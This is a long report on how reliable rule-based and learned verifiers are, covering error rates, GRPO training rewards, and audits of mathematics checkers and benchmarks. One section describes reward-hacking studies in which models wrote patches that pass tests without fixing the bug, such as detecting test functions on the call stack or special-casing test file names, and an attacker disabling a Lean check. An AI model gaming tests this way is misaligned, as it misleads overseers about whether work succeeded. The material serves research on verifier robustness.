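# How reliable learned models are as verifiers, and how they can be attacked

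## What a verifier is and how its errors are counted

A verifier is anything that takes a candidate output, such as an answer, a proof, a citation or a proposed action, and returns a verdict on it. The verdict is either accept or reject, or a score that someone later turns into one of the two. If the answer key for a mathematics question reads "1/2" and a language model answers "0.5", a program that compares the two strings character by character always rejects the answer. A second language model, shown the question, the key and the answer and asked whether the answer matches the key, will almost certainly say that it does. That reply is not guaranteed, however, and the same model may occasionally accept "0.05" too.

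*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four better programs, mathematics checkers that each extract a piece of text, normalise it and compare it with the key. One of them tries an exact string match, then a numerical comparison with a relative tolerance of 0.01%, then symbolic algebra. The numerical comparison is enough to match "0.5" with "1/2", but it also accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000, a difference of exactly 0.01%. People have to write every such rule in advance, and a rule that accepts more correct answers can also accept wrong ones.

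### Kinds of verifier

A verifier that is a fixed program is called a deterministic check, or in many papers a rule-based verifier. Examples include test suites, which run a candidate program on chosen inputs, and proof checkers such as Lean. A trained model that gives verdicts is a learned verifier, which papers also call an "LLM judge", "model-based verifier" or "generative reward model". A learned verifier has the advantage that it can use context. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists 0.5π and 90°, and "3 hours" and "180 minutes", as equivalent pairs that hand-written rules tend to miss. Deterministic checks can also be wrong, but each gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same input, which makes its mistakes easier to find.

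Both verifiers in the opening case were given the answer key, so they were reference-based. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, also counts a test suite as a reference. A reference-free verifier gets only the question and the candidate answer, and has to work out whether 0.5 is right. That is a different and usually harder task, so an error rate measured with a key is a poor guide to how the same model will do without one.

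Learned verifiers also differ in whether they reason before they decide. A discriminative verifier outputs its verdict directly, often as a number between 0 and 1. A generative verifier first writes out an examination of the candidate. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained both sorts, and illustrate the difference with a word problem about someone who drops a $60 cable package for streaming services. Two of the services cost $10 each, with 20% off for the pair, and the candidate solution charges $8 for both together instead of $16. The discriminative verifier scored this wrong solution 0.999. The generative one worked through the steps, found the missing "each" and gave 0.0015, a figure that comes from sampling several written examinations and averaging the probability of "Yes" at the end of each. One hand-picked example proves little about reliability,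 but it does show what the written reasoning is for. (The same paper also trains a model that answers "Yes" or "No" at once and calls it generative; in the usage of Huang and colleagues, who go by whether the model writes out its reasoning, it would be discriminative.)

When a task has no single right answer, a verifier can check the output against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that it judges one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics for medical, legal and financial tasks. Its medical score adds up the weights of all criteria that the response meets, including negative weights for faults, and divides by the sum of the positive weights. If the positive weights total 10, a response that earns 8 of them and commits a fault worth −2 scores 0.6. A mistaken verdict on one criterion shifts the score in proportion to that criterion's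 weight, whereas a mistake about a single final answer flips the whole result.

### Where verifiers are used

Verifiers are most familiar from benchmarks, where a model's reported accuracy is the share of its answers that a verifier accepted. Verifiers also choose among candidate answers. In best-of-N selection, a model produces N answers and the user receives the one the verifier scores highest. In rejection sampling, the model generates answers until the verifier accepts one. A verifier can also block an agent's command before it runs, or hold back a document whose citations do not support its claims. In training, verifiers supply rewards, so their errors affect what the model learns.

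This last kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a reward model on human preferences and used its scores as the reward. RLVR replaces that model with a verification function. The model in training, called the policy, answers a question. A program then extracts the final answer and compares it with the key, and the policy receives a fixed reward if they match and nothing if they do not. Training makes rewarded answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied the same idea to mathematics, code and logic, and had the policy put its final answer in a box so that a rule-based program could find it. Its developers did not use learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies exploit them. Others have since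 reintroduced learned verifiers for subjects where no simple rule can check the answers.

The usual algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and the verifier gives each a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then works out the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the group's rewards, converts each reward into an advantage,

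$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s},$$

and adjusts the policy so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less so. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, with a reward of 1 for each. Those two get an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six about −0.58. If it accepts only one, that one gets 2.65. If it accepts all or none, every advantage is zero and the question teaches nothing. A lone acceptance therefore gets the strongest push, whether or not the answer was right. Gupta and Joshi put the general point bluntly: GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

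### Counting the errors

A verifier can err by accepting a wrong output, which is a false positive, or by rejecting a correct one, which is a false negative. The running example in this report is an imaginary verifier, and the table shows its verdicts on 1,000 candidate outputs, half of them correct.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | 450 (true positives) | 50 (false negatives) | 500 |
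| **Output is wrong** | 100 (false positives) | 400 (true negatives) | 500 |

The rows give the two rates that describe the verifier. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, here 450/500 = 0.9. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, here 100/500 = 0.2. Some papers instead report specificity, which is 1 − FPR. The first column gives precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, here 450/550, or about 82%.

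Precision is what a user of accepted answers cares about, and it is not a property of the verifier alone. It depends on the base rate $p$, the share of candidates that are correct to begin with:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{\text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)}.$$

If the same verifier judges 1,000 candidates of which only one in ten is correct, it accepts 90 of the 100 correct ones and 180 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 33% of the candidates it accepts are correct. If only one in a hundred is correct, that figure falls to about 4%. The verifier is the same in each case, but the questions are harder or the model answering them is weaker. Its rejections become more reliable as correct candidates become rarer. When one in ten is correct, 720 of its 730 rejections are right.

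This is easy to overlook in sampling. If a model fails a question repeatedly and then produces one answer that passes, the failures are evidence that correct answers to that question are rare, and therefore that the passing answer is a false positive. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this effect formally and finds in its data that the share of false positives rises with the number of attempts a question needed.

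In a similar case from Meta, *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that look for policy violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% are violations. Here "positive" means a violation, which is the rare class. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, but its precision is only 0.32. Judge B catches 57% and clears 92%, and its accuracy is higher, at 0.90 to Judge A's 0.85. A judge that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of about 0.92, which is a good reason not to choose a judge by accuracy.

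Collot and colleagues recommend Youden's index instead, $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, which does not move with the base rate. It prefers judge A, 0.61 to 0.49. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use the same index for verifiers that supply training rewards. A perfect verifier has $J = 1$. At $J = 0$ the verifier accepts right and wrong outputs equally often and carries no information, and below zero it favours the wrong ones. (Balanced accuracy, which some papers report, is the same quantity rescaled to $(J+1)/2$.)

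Collot and colleagues show that when a verifier scores a benchmark, the measured gap between any two models is $J$ times the true gap, provided the verifier's error rates are the same for both. In the running example, $J = 0.7$. A model that is right 50% of the time gets a measured score of 55%, and a model that is right 10% of the time gets 27%, so the true gap of 40 points shrinks to 28.

For other uses, $J$ leaves out too much. A verifier with TPR 0.7 and FPR 0 also has $J = 0.7$, yet everything it accepts is correct at any base rate. That verifier is much better for someone who can draw many candidates. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) points out that a verifier with many candidates to choose from can miss correct answers and still be useful if its acceptances are reliable. Reporting both rates is safer than reporting any single summary of them.

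Both rates are averages. An FPR of 0.2 might mean that the verifier accepts each wrong answer with probability 0.2. It could also mean that the verifier always accepts a particular fifth of wrong answers, such as those that end in a confident summary. The table is the same in both cases, but in the second, a policy in training can learn to get wrong answers accepted by writing confident summaries. A wrong answer that the verifier reliably accepts and the policy can learn to produce is an exploitable false positive.

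### Three places where an error can start

The reference or criterion may be wrong. If the key wrongly gives "1/3", both verifiers in the opening case will mark "0.5" as an error. Such mistakes are not rare even in widely used datasets. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are faulty. A proof checker such as Lean can establish that a proof proves the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Similarly, a rubric may leave out something important, and improving the model that applies it will not help.

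A verifier may also reject a mathematically correct answer because it fails to extract the answer properly before comparing it with the reference. Xin found that two configurations of one popular library accept the fraction one-half but reject the same fraction with a full stop after it. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives an example in which a model correctly answered with a set of ten numbers but split them between two boxes of five. Two rule-based checkers rejected the answer, while a third and a language model used as judge accepted it.

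Finally, the verdict may be wrong even when the reference is correct and the verifier checks the right piece of text. This happens when the tolerance accepts 10,001 for 10,000, or when a learned verifier makes an arithmetic mistake or approves an invalid argument that reads well.

It matters which of the three has occurred, because a team that replaces its checker with a larger model wastes money if the fault is in the key. Crashes and timeouts need a separate count, since the verifier returns no verdict in those cases. The share of inputs on which it returns a verdict is its coverage. Xin warns that without a separate count, a verifier that crashes on every wrong answer would have an FPR of zero.

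All these counts also depend on an oracle, a more trusted judgment of which outputs are correct, and the oracle is often imperfect itself. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) measures learned verifiers of code against the unit tests of MBPP, a programming benchmark, but Gupta and Joshi report that some programs that pass those tests fail more extensive ones. Plesner and colleagues distinguish an unattainable oracle from the "golden" verifiers they use in its place, which are frontier language models. They stress that they measure agreement with those models, not correctness.

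### Is checking easier than producing?

For some problems, checking an answer is easier than producing one, and many people expect verifiers to be reliable because this seems true in general. Filling in a Sudoku grid may take a long search, but one pass over the rows, columns and boxes shows whether a filled grid is valid. Complexity theory defines the class NP by the existence of such a quick check. The check guarantees a correct verdict only if the verifier carries it out, however, and a language model that reads a grid and writes "correct" may not have done so. Many other outputs can't be checked this way. Given only the answer "0.5" and no answer key, a verifier has to solve the problem again, and may make the same mistake as the first model.

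Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested the expectation with 37 models on nine benchmarks, without reference answers. They measure a verifier's gain as its precision minus the accuracy of the model whose answers it checks. In the running example, the gain is 32 points when half the candidates are correct. Mathematical and logical tasks, including Sudoku, tended to show larger gains, as expected. However, models gained least from checking their own answers, and models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or closely related models.

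*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that check their own answers to questions about medical images, found that the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the running example, that ratio is 2.25. Taken at face value, a ratio of 56 means that a verifier that rejects 2% of correct answers accepts about 53% of wrong ones.

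## Rules and models compared on judging whether an answer is correct

Most published comparisons of rules with models concern the narrow task of deciding whether a mathematical answer means the same thing as the answer key. A rule-based checker first extracts the answer from the model's text, for instance by taking whatever is in the last box. It then normalises the answer and the key, rewriting both into a common form, and compares them.

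Suppose the answer key is `\frac{1}{2}`, which is one-half in LaTeX, the typesetting language models use for formulas, and the model's boxed answer is `\dfrac{1}{2}.` with a full stop. The command `\dfrac` prints the same fraction slightly larger. If the normaliser deletes the full stop and changes `\dfrac` to `\frac`, the strings match and the checker accepts the answer. If the normaliser has no rule for the full stop, the checker may be unable to read the answer as a formula, and so reject a correct answer or crash. If the model writes 0.5 instead, the checker needs a numerical comparison, because tidying the strings can't make them match. To match x² + 2x + 1 with (x + 1)², it needs symbolic algebra, typically a call to the Python library SymPy to test whether the difference simplifies to zero.

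### Testing a checker with rewrites of its own key

To measure how often these steps fail without labelling thousands of answers by hand, Xin rewrites reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, for example by adding a line break or leaving a fraction unreduced. The checker is then given the original as the key and the rewrite as the answer. It should always accept, so every rejection is a false negative. Xin finds false positives in the same way, using rewrites that do change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number.

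The audit applied 43 rewrites to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. About 114,000 of those verdicts concern equivalent rewrites within the advertised scope of the checker in question, and they produce these figures:

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Coverage | Accepted, where there was a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
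| Cascade of string, numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction (the default) | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression extraction | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

Hugging Face, which publishes the Math-Verify library, had earlier reported that about 94% of reference answers pass when a checker compares each one with itself, and had attributed the rest to LaTeX parsing. Xin's results show that this figure applies to one checker on one set of answers. The two configurations of Math-Verify disagree on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs, so changing one setting, which papers rarely report, can change a model's benchmark score.

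The string normaliser's first place is misleading, because its score leaves out sets and unreduced fractions, which are outside its scope. It rejects all 2,696 of them. If they were counted, it would accept about 87%, level with the cascade, and the plain-expression configuration would fall to about 42%. The last column only measures how the checkers treat correct answers, so a program that accepted everything would also get 100%.

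According to Xin, the main cause of false rejections is whitespace and punctuation, which account for 93.0% of the default configuration's failures and 74.1% of the plain-expression configuration's. These shares are high partly because about half of the equivalent pairs in the test are whitespace or punctuation rewrites. Failure rates are a fairer measure. The default configuration rejects 37% of those rewrites and less than 3% of the others, which supports Xin's finding. For the plain-expression configuration the rates are 50% and 38%, so it often fails for other reasons too. The calling program can easily remove stray full stops and line breaks before the comparison. It also has to extract the answer properly, because three of the checkers accept only between 28% and 49% of correct answers when they are given a whole phrase beginning "The answer is".

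Three checkers rejected every answer that was off by one. The cascade accepts errors of up to 0.01% of the key, so it rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers where the key was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 where the key was 10,000 or more. Its overall false positive rate of 16% therefore depends on how many large numbers Xin included. For off-by-one answers, the rate would be 0% on school arithmetic with small answers and 100% on questions about city populations.

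### What rules miss in real answers

Models do not produce all these rewrites equally often, so the audit can't say how many correct answers a checker will reject in use. Huang and colleagues measured that on real answers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, collected answers from two ordinary models and two reasoning models, and had GPT-4o decide which answers matched the key. Two people who labelled a sample of 1,000 agreed with GPT-4o almost completely, with a kappa of 0.93. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)

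Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers. The checker in the training framework VERL mostly matches strings, while Math-Verify and the Qwen-Math checker parse LaTeX. The table gives their recall on answers from the larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The last row comes from a separate test on general science questions.

| Dataset | VERL | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
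| Math | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepscaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Precision was 0.99 or higher on all the mathematics datasets and 0.98 or higher on science, so an answer that these rules accepted was almost always correct. The paper's introduction gives an average recall of 86%, which is the VERL checker's average on the four mathematics datasets. The two checkers that parse LaTeX average 92% and 93%.

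Recall also falls as the answering model gets stronger. With Math-Verify as the checker, recall averages 0.92 for the two reasoning models, lower than for the two weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to questions that only strong models can solve, whose answers tend to have more complicated forms. In one example, the answer key gives the number of points where a polygon's diagonals cross as the binomial coefficient "n choose 4". The model gave the equivalent answer n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, but the rule-based checker marked it incorrect. A checker that seems adequate for one model may therefore reject a larger share of correct answers from a stronger one.

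Huang and colleagues tested whether learned verifiers could recover correct answers that Math-Verify had missed. They gave several verifiers only the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, a hard set in which roughly one in six was correct.

| Learned verifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, general-purpose | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, general-purpose | 0.79 | 0.59 |
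| xVerify-3B, trained to verify | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| general-verifier (1.5B), trained to verify | 0.90 | 0.86 |

(The numbers with a "B" are model sizes in billions of parameters.) With one correct answer in six, these figures correspond to false positive rates of only about 2% to 3%. On the complete Skywork-OR1 answers, general-verifier alone has a recall of 0.958 and a precision of 0.980, compared with 0.877 and 0.988 for Math-Verify. It misses two-thirds fewer correct answers, and its precision is less than one percentage point lower. Another small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was not trained as a verifier, accepts only 72% of the correct answers in that set, fewer than the rules do. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model overthinking easy cases.

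These are good results for learned verifiers, with two reservations. First, the labels come from GPT-4o, itself a language model, and humans checked a general sample rather than focusing on the rejected answers, where GPT-4o and a learned verifier are most likely to make the same mistake. Second, the answers were genuine attempts to answer the question, and general-verifier is much easier to fool with text written to fool it.

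The abstract of *TinyV* reports that over 38% of model responses in a large mathematics dataset "suffer from false negatives", which is easy to misread as a false negative rate. Gupta and Joshi clarify that the figure is a share of *rejected* responses, 38.5% of 226,000 of which were correct. A checker that rejects only 10% of correct answers will produce a similar figure if about 86% of all the answers are correct, because there are then few wrong answers for it to reject.

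### Both error rates on one benchmark

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how false positives and false negatives affect training. Its example of a false negative is a checker that marks 12/36 wrong because the answer key lists 1/3. Whether that happens depends on the checker. In Xin's audit, the default Math-Verify accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions, the string normaliser rejected them all, and the cascade returned no verdict on any. Gupta and Joshi report the error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. The rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives. The language model did worse on both, with 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

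To see what this means for a user, take 1,000 answers to hard questions, of which 200 are correct.

| | Rule-based checker | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 179 | 168 |
| Correct answers rejected | 21 | 32 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 269 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 800 | 531 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 100% | 38% |

Most of the 437 answers the language model accepts are wrong. If 800 out of 1,000 answers were correct, it would accept about 670 correct answers and 67 wrong ones, so 91% of those it accepted would be correct. Someone who tested it on easy questions would therefore notice few problems. Youden's index is 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the model.

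A false positive rate of 33.6% is more than ten times the learned verifiers' rate on the answers that Math-Verify had rejected. The two studies used different models and different data, which is enough to produce such a gap. Some learned verifiers are more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, although the wrong responses in that test were artificial. An error rate for "a language model as judge" is therefore of little use without the name of the model and the kind of answers it judged.

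### Rules that accept wrong work

Rules are fairly safe against false positives when they compare a short answer with a key, but the zero in Cai and colleagues' results does not show that rules are safe in general. A test suite for a program checks behaviour on only a few chosen inputs, so it can miss errors on the others.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for the resulting false positives in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each task comes with tests and the developers' fix, known as the gold patch. A language model was given the bug report, the tests and the first lines of the gold patch, and was asked to write a patch that passes the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the tests on each attempt and compared every passing patch with the gold patch, line by line and then by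 running both on 6 to 12 further inputs. A task counts as hackable if at least one passing patch behaves differently from the gold patch.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, an average of 57.8% were hackable over three runs. One patch set its SSL variables only for the exact file names used in the test. Another checked the call stack for the two test functions and skipped the fix only when it found them.

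The first version of the paper gave 28.6%, and both Xin and Gupta and Joshi still quote it as 28.5%. It counted 14 tasks, but on three of them the only passing "exploits" were the correct fix. The current figures may also be too high, because a patch that differs from the gold patch can be a legitimate alternative. If only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions count, the rates drop to 8.2% and 21.8%. The 49 tasks come from just two projects. A model in training also would not see the gold patch, and when Rajan withheld it, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%.

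These rates all describe what a determined attacker can get past the tests. To study ordinary work, Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and were then used to train a coding model. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix on a case that the task describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the differences and judged that 6.9% of the 873 patches were wrong fixes and that the other differences were harmless or unclear. A similar procedure gave 5.4% and 2.3% in two other training sets. On the public leaderboard of DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) were wrong. TestJack, a different audit with its own rule for what is wrong, counts 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark as wrong. Rajan's count is a lower bound, and the true rate could lie almost anywhere between the two.

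The reviews are also some of the newest evidence on learned verifiers. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same differences in behaviour without seeing the first review, it agreed with Opus 5.5 on 79% of them, with a kappa of 0.58. The two models agreed that 6.4% of the patches were wrong, and at least one model called 10.5% wrong. No person labelled the cases, so nobody knows which model was right when they disagreed. Whether a difference in behaviour matters is harder to judge than whether two formulas are equal, and two strong models of late 2026 do not judge it reliably.

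In another part of the study, Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits and a judge model decide whether each test would do so. Running the test gave a definite result for 61 of the judge's 92 positive verdicts and confirmed 31 of them. About half of the verdicts that could be checked were therefore wrong, although one run of the test suite is enough to answer the question. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 wrongly rejected it, because a deterministic test can still reject correct work when a model has written it badly.

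Numerical graders have a weakness much like the cascade's. For 40 tasks in a benchmark of scientific computing, Rajan corrupted the reference outputs in known ways, such as rescaling them or shuffling rows, and ran them through the real graders. Five of the 40 graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One passed a map whose values were all 34% too high. Another gave full marks when the locations of the optimum were missing, since it checked only the number of rows and the minimum value. The language models that attacked these five tasks had found none of these flaws. They look for shortcuts, whereas systematic corruption also finds loose tolerances and fields that the grader never reads. Even a Lean task in another benchmark accepted a proof after the attacker's code had switched off the check that Lean's guarantee depends on.

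### Complicated formulas and general science

Rule-based checkers fall furthest behind model-based ones when the answer is a long formula. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, built a benchmark whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions. SymPy-based checking failed there for trivial reasons. It treated −4ni and −4in as different because only one had the imaginary unit in upright type. It also failed when the answer key began with "The generating function is" and used the index n where the model's answer used m.

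To compare verifiers, Aggarwal and colleagues ran Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 on answers from two GPT-OSS models. They sampled 200 answers on which the two verifiers disagreed, half accepted only by Math-Verify and half only by o3. Two people labelled each answer, and the 168 answers they agreed on make up Principia VerifyBench.

| Verifier | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
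| Math-Verify | 6.0% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | 82.7% | 83.1% | 93.2% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 81.6% | 90.7% | 65.3% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 88.7% | 93.8% | 80.0% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 91.7% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.5% | 92.2% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.6% | 95.8% | 92.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 97.2% | 92.0% |
| o3 | 94.1% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

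Math-Verify's 6% comes only from cases where it disagreed with o3, so it doesn't measure accuracy on ordinary answers. Exactly one of the two was right in each case, which is why their scores add up to 100%. When they disagree about a complicated formula, o3 is right about 16 times as often. Math-Verify both accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. Its precision and recall imply that it accepted 93 of the 168 answers and that 88 of those were wrong. Its 99% precision on short mathematical answers evidently does not carry over to every kind of formula. The test can't show how common such false acceptances are overall, because the sampling fixed their number in advance.

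CompassVerifier and general-verifier, both trained specifically to verify, did worse than general-purpose models, and CompassVerifier's main fault was rejecting correct answers. Qwen3-4B did better than a CompassVerifier model eight times its size. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first, even though all the answers came from it or the smaller GPT-OSS model. Lu and colleagues found that models tend to accept wrong answers from themselves and closely related models, but their verifiers had no answer key, and having one may remove much of that problem.

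A model that judges single pairs well can still be inconsistent across them. Aggarwal and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B to sort eight answers to the same question into groups of equivalent ones. Sometimes the model found the first answer equivalent to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third, so they had to add a procedure that cross-checks each verdict against the others. The cascade's tolerance produces the same inconsistency, though anyone can predict exactly where it will occur. For example, the cascade matches 10,000 with 10,001 and 10,001 with 10,002, but not 10,000 with 10,002.

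In science, recognizing that two answers are equivalent often requires knowledge of the subject as well as algebra. A symbolic comparison cannot establish that "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" are the same answer, for example. In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested learned verifiers on answers by the reasoning model QwQ-32B to 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, which specialists had labelled. They did not test a rule-based checker, so their results cannot be compared directly with the recall of 0.35 to 0.58 that rules reached on general science.

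They do show how differently learned verifiers can err. When the verifiers saw the complete response but could write only eight tokens (word fragments), xVerify-8B, a model trained to verify, had an accuracy of 90.0% and accepted 85.5% of the correct answers (its recall). The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy of 83.5% and a recall of 93.7%. Given the mix of correct and wrong answers, these figures imply that Qwen2.5-7B accepted roughly a quarter of the wrong answers and xVerify-8B about 5%. In mathematics alone, however, xVerify-8B accepted only 56% of the correct answers, a smaller share than the rules accepted in any of Huang and colleagues' mathematics datasets.

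The reasoning models could not reach a verdict within eight tokens. When Li and colleagues allowed them about 4,000, Qwen3-14B reached an accuracy of 91.1% and a recall of 93.7%, slightly better than the specialists on both. This fits the ranking in Principia VerifyBench. These results may understate how well the general-purpose models can do, since every verifier used the prompt designed for xVerify.

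### Which to use for which task

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an unrelated benchmark with the same name, breaks the comparison down by type of answer. It contains 1,000 questions on general, logical and mathematical reasoning, each with one correct and one wrong response that people have labelled. A second set, VerifyBench-Hard, has 1,000 responses on which five strong language models split three to two. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

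| Answer type | Math-Verify | GPT-4o | Math-Verify, hard set | GPT-4o, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 83.6 | 94.8 | 76.2 | 71.4 |
| Expression | 72.0 | 90.2 | 83.0 | 65.9 |
| Multiple choice | 19.4 | 96.8 | 8.4 | 75.4 |
| Free text | 8.6 | 90.8 | 10.4 | 71.3 |
| All | 45.9 | 93.2 | 32.5 | 72.6 |

Half of the responses in the first set are wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would score 50%. Math-Verify scored far lower on free text, at 8.6%, most likely because it returned no verdict and the scoring counted this as an error. In the hard set, 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, so rejecting everything would score 70.9%, and GPT-4o's 72.6% is only 1.7 points higher. The hard set also selects against language models, because it consists of cases on which they disagreed, just as Principia VerifyBench selects against Math-Verify, so neither set gives an error rate for everyday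 use.

A rule is a good choice for checking numbers and short expressions. It takes almost no compute, the answers it accepts are nearly always correct, and most of its false rejections come from formatting problems that a programmer can fix once the rewrites have exposed them. The tolerance needs to suit the size of the answers, and integers don't need one.

Rules also suit multiple-choice answers. Math-Verify scored 19.4% on them because it parses formulas rather than option letters. Aggarwal and colleagues consider it straightforward to check for an exact match on the chosen option, and the remaining difficulty is extracting the letter reliably.

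A model is a better choice than rules for free text, units, chemical names and long formulas, provided that it has the reference answer. Without the reference answer, it loses much of its advantage. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on Yan and colleagues' first set fell from 90.0% to 74.0% when they withheld it. In the two most recent comparisons, general-purpose models that were allowed to reason did at least as well as small specialised verifiers, though they cost more to run. If accepted answers must be correct even when correct answers are rare, verifiers should be chosen by their false positive rate.

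All the learned verifiers in these tests of equivalence date from 2024 and 2025. Models of late 2026 are far better at mathematics and probably make fewer mistakes caused by bad algebra, so the figures are more likely to understate how well a current model would do than to overstate it. Even with better algebra, a model would still use more compute than a string comparison and give less repeatable results.

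For code, running the program is better evidence than a model's opinion of it, but passing the existing tests is weak evidence when there are few of them or when the patch's author could read them. A sensible division of labour, based on Rajan's procedure, is for a model to propose more inputs, the computer to run the candidate patch and a trusted fix on them, and a reviewer to look only at the cases where the results differ. Where no trusted fix exists, as with most new software, this comparison is impossible, and a new test written by a model needs checking before anyone relies on it to reject a patch.

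## Checking consistency, citations and compliance with written rules

Comparing an answer with a key is a single check, but most requests set several requirements, and a program can check only some of them. Suppose someone asks a language model to summarise a drug trial in at most 50 words, to use only documents D1 to D3, and to return the summary and its source in JSON, a common format for structured data. The model returns "The drug caused headaches in 9% of patients" and cites D2. D2 contains the sentence "Headaches occurred in 37 of 412 treated patients (9%) and in 9% of the placebo group."

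| Requirement | What can check it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The output is valid JSON with both fields | A program | Accept |
| The summary has at most 50 words | A program | Accept (8 words) |
| The source is on the list | A program | Accept |
| The figure 9% appears in D2 | A program | Accept |
| D2 supports the sentence | A person or a learned verifier | Reject |

The word "caused" makes the sentence wrong, because patients on the placebo had headaches just as often. Searching D2 for words and numbers can't reveal this error.

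Splitting the request saves money, since a program can reject a 60-word summary before any model reads it. It also reduces errors. If a model judged all five requirements and got each right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right 59% of the time. If a program checked the first four without error and the model judged only the fifth, all five would be right 90% of the time.

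### Word counts, formats and other written rules

A program can check a length limit, a required heading, a JSON schema (a list of the fields an output must have and their types) or a permission exactly, but someone has to define the rule precisely first. For a word limit, they have to decide whether "follow-up" counts as one word or two. An agent that may write only to the folder `reports` might ask to write to `reports/../payroll`, which leads to a different folder, so the program has to resolve the path before checking whether it is allowed. Deciding whether the user would want a file changed at all takes judgment.

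In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models judge single criteria. They took instructions and criteria from existing benchmarks, collected responses from open models, and asked four strong models which criteria each response met. They discarded every criterion on which all four agreed, then had the four judge the remaining criteria one at a time. The 2,034 items on which the four now agreed became the easy set. For the rest, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 items on which those two agreed became the hard set.

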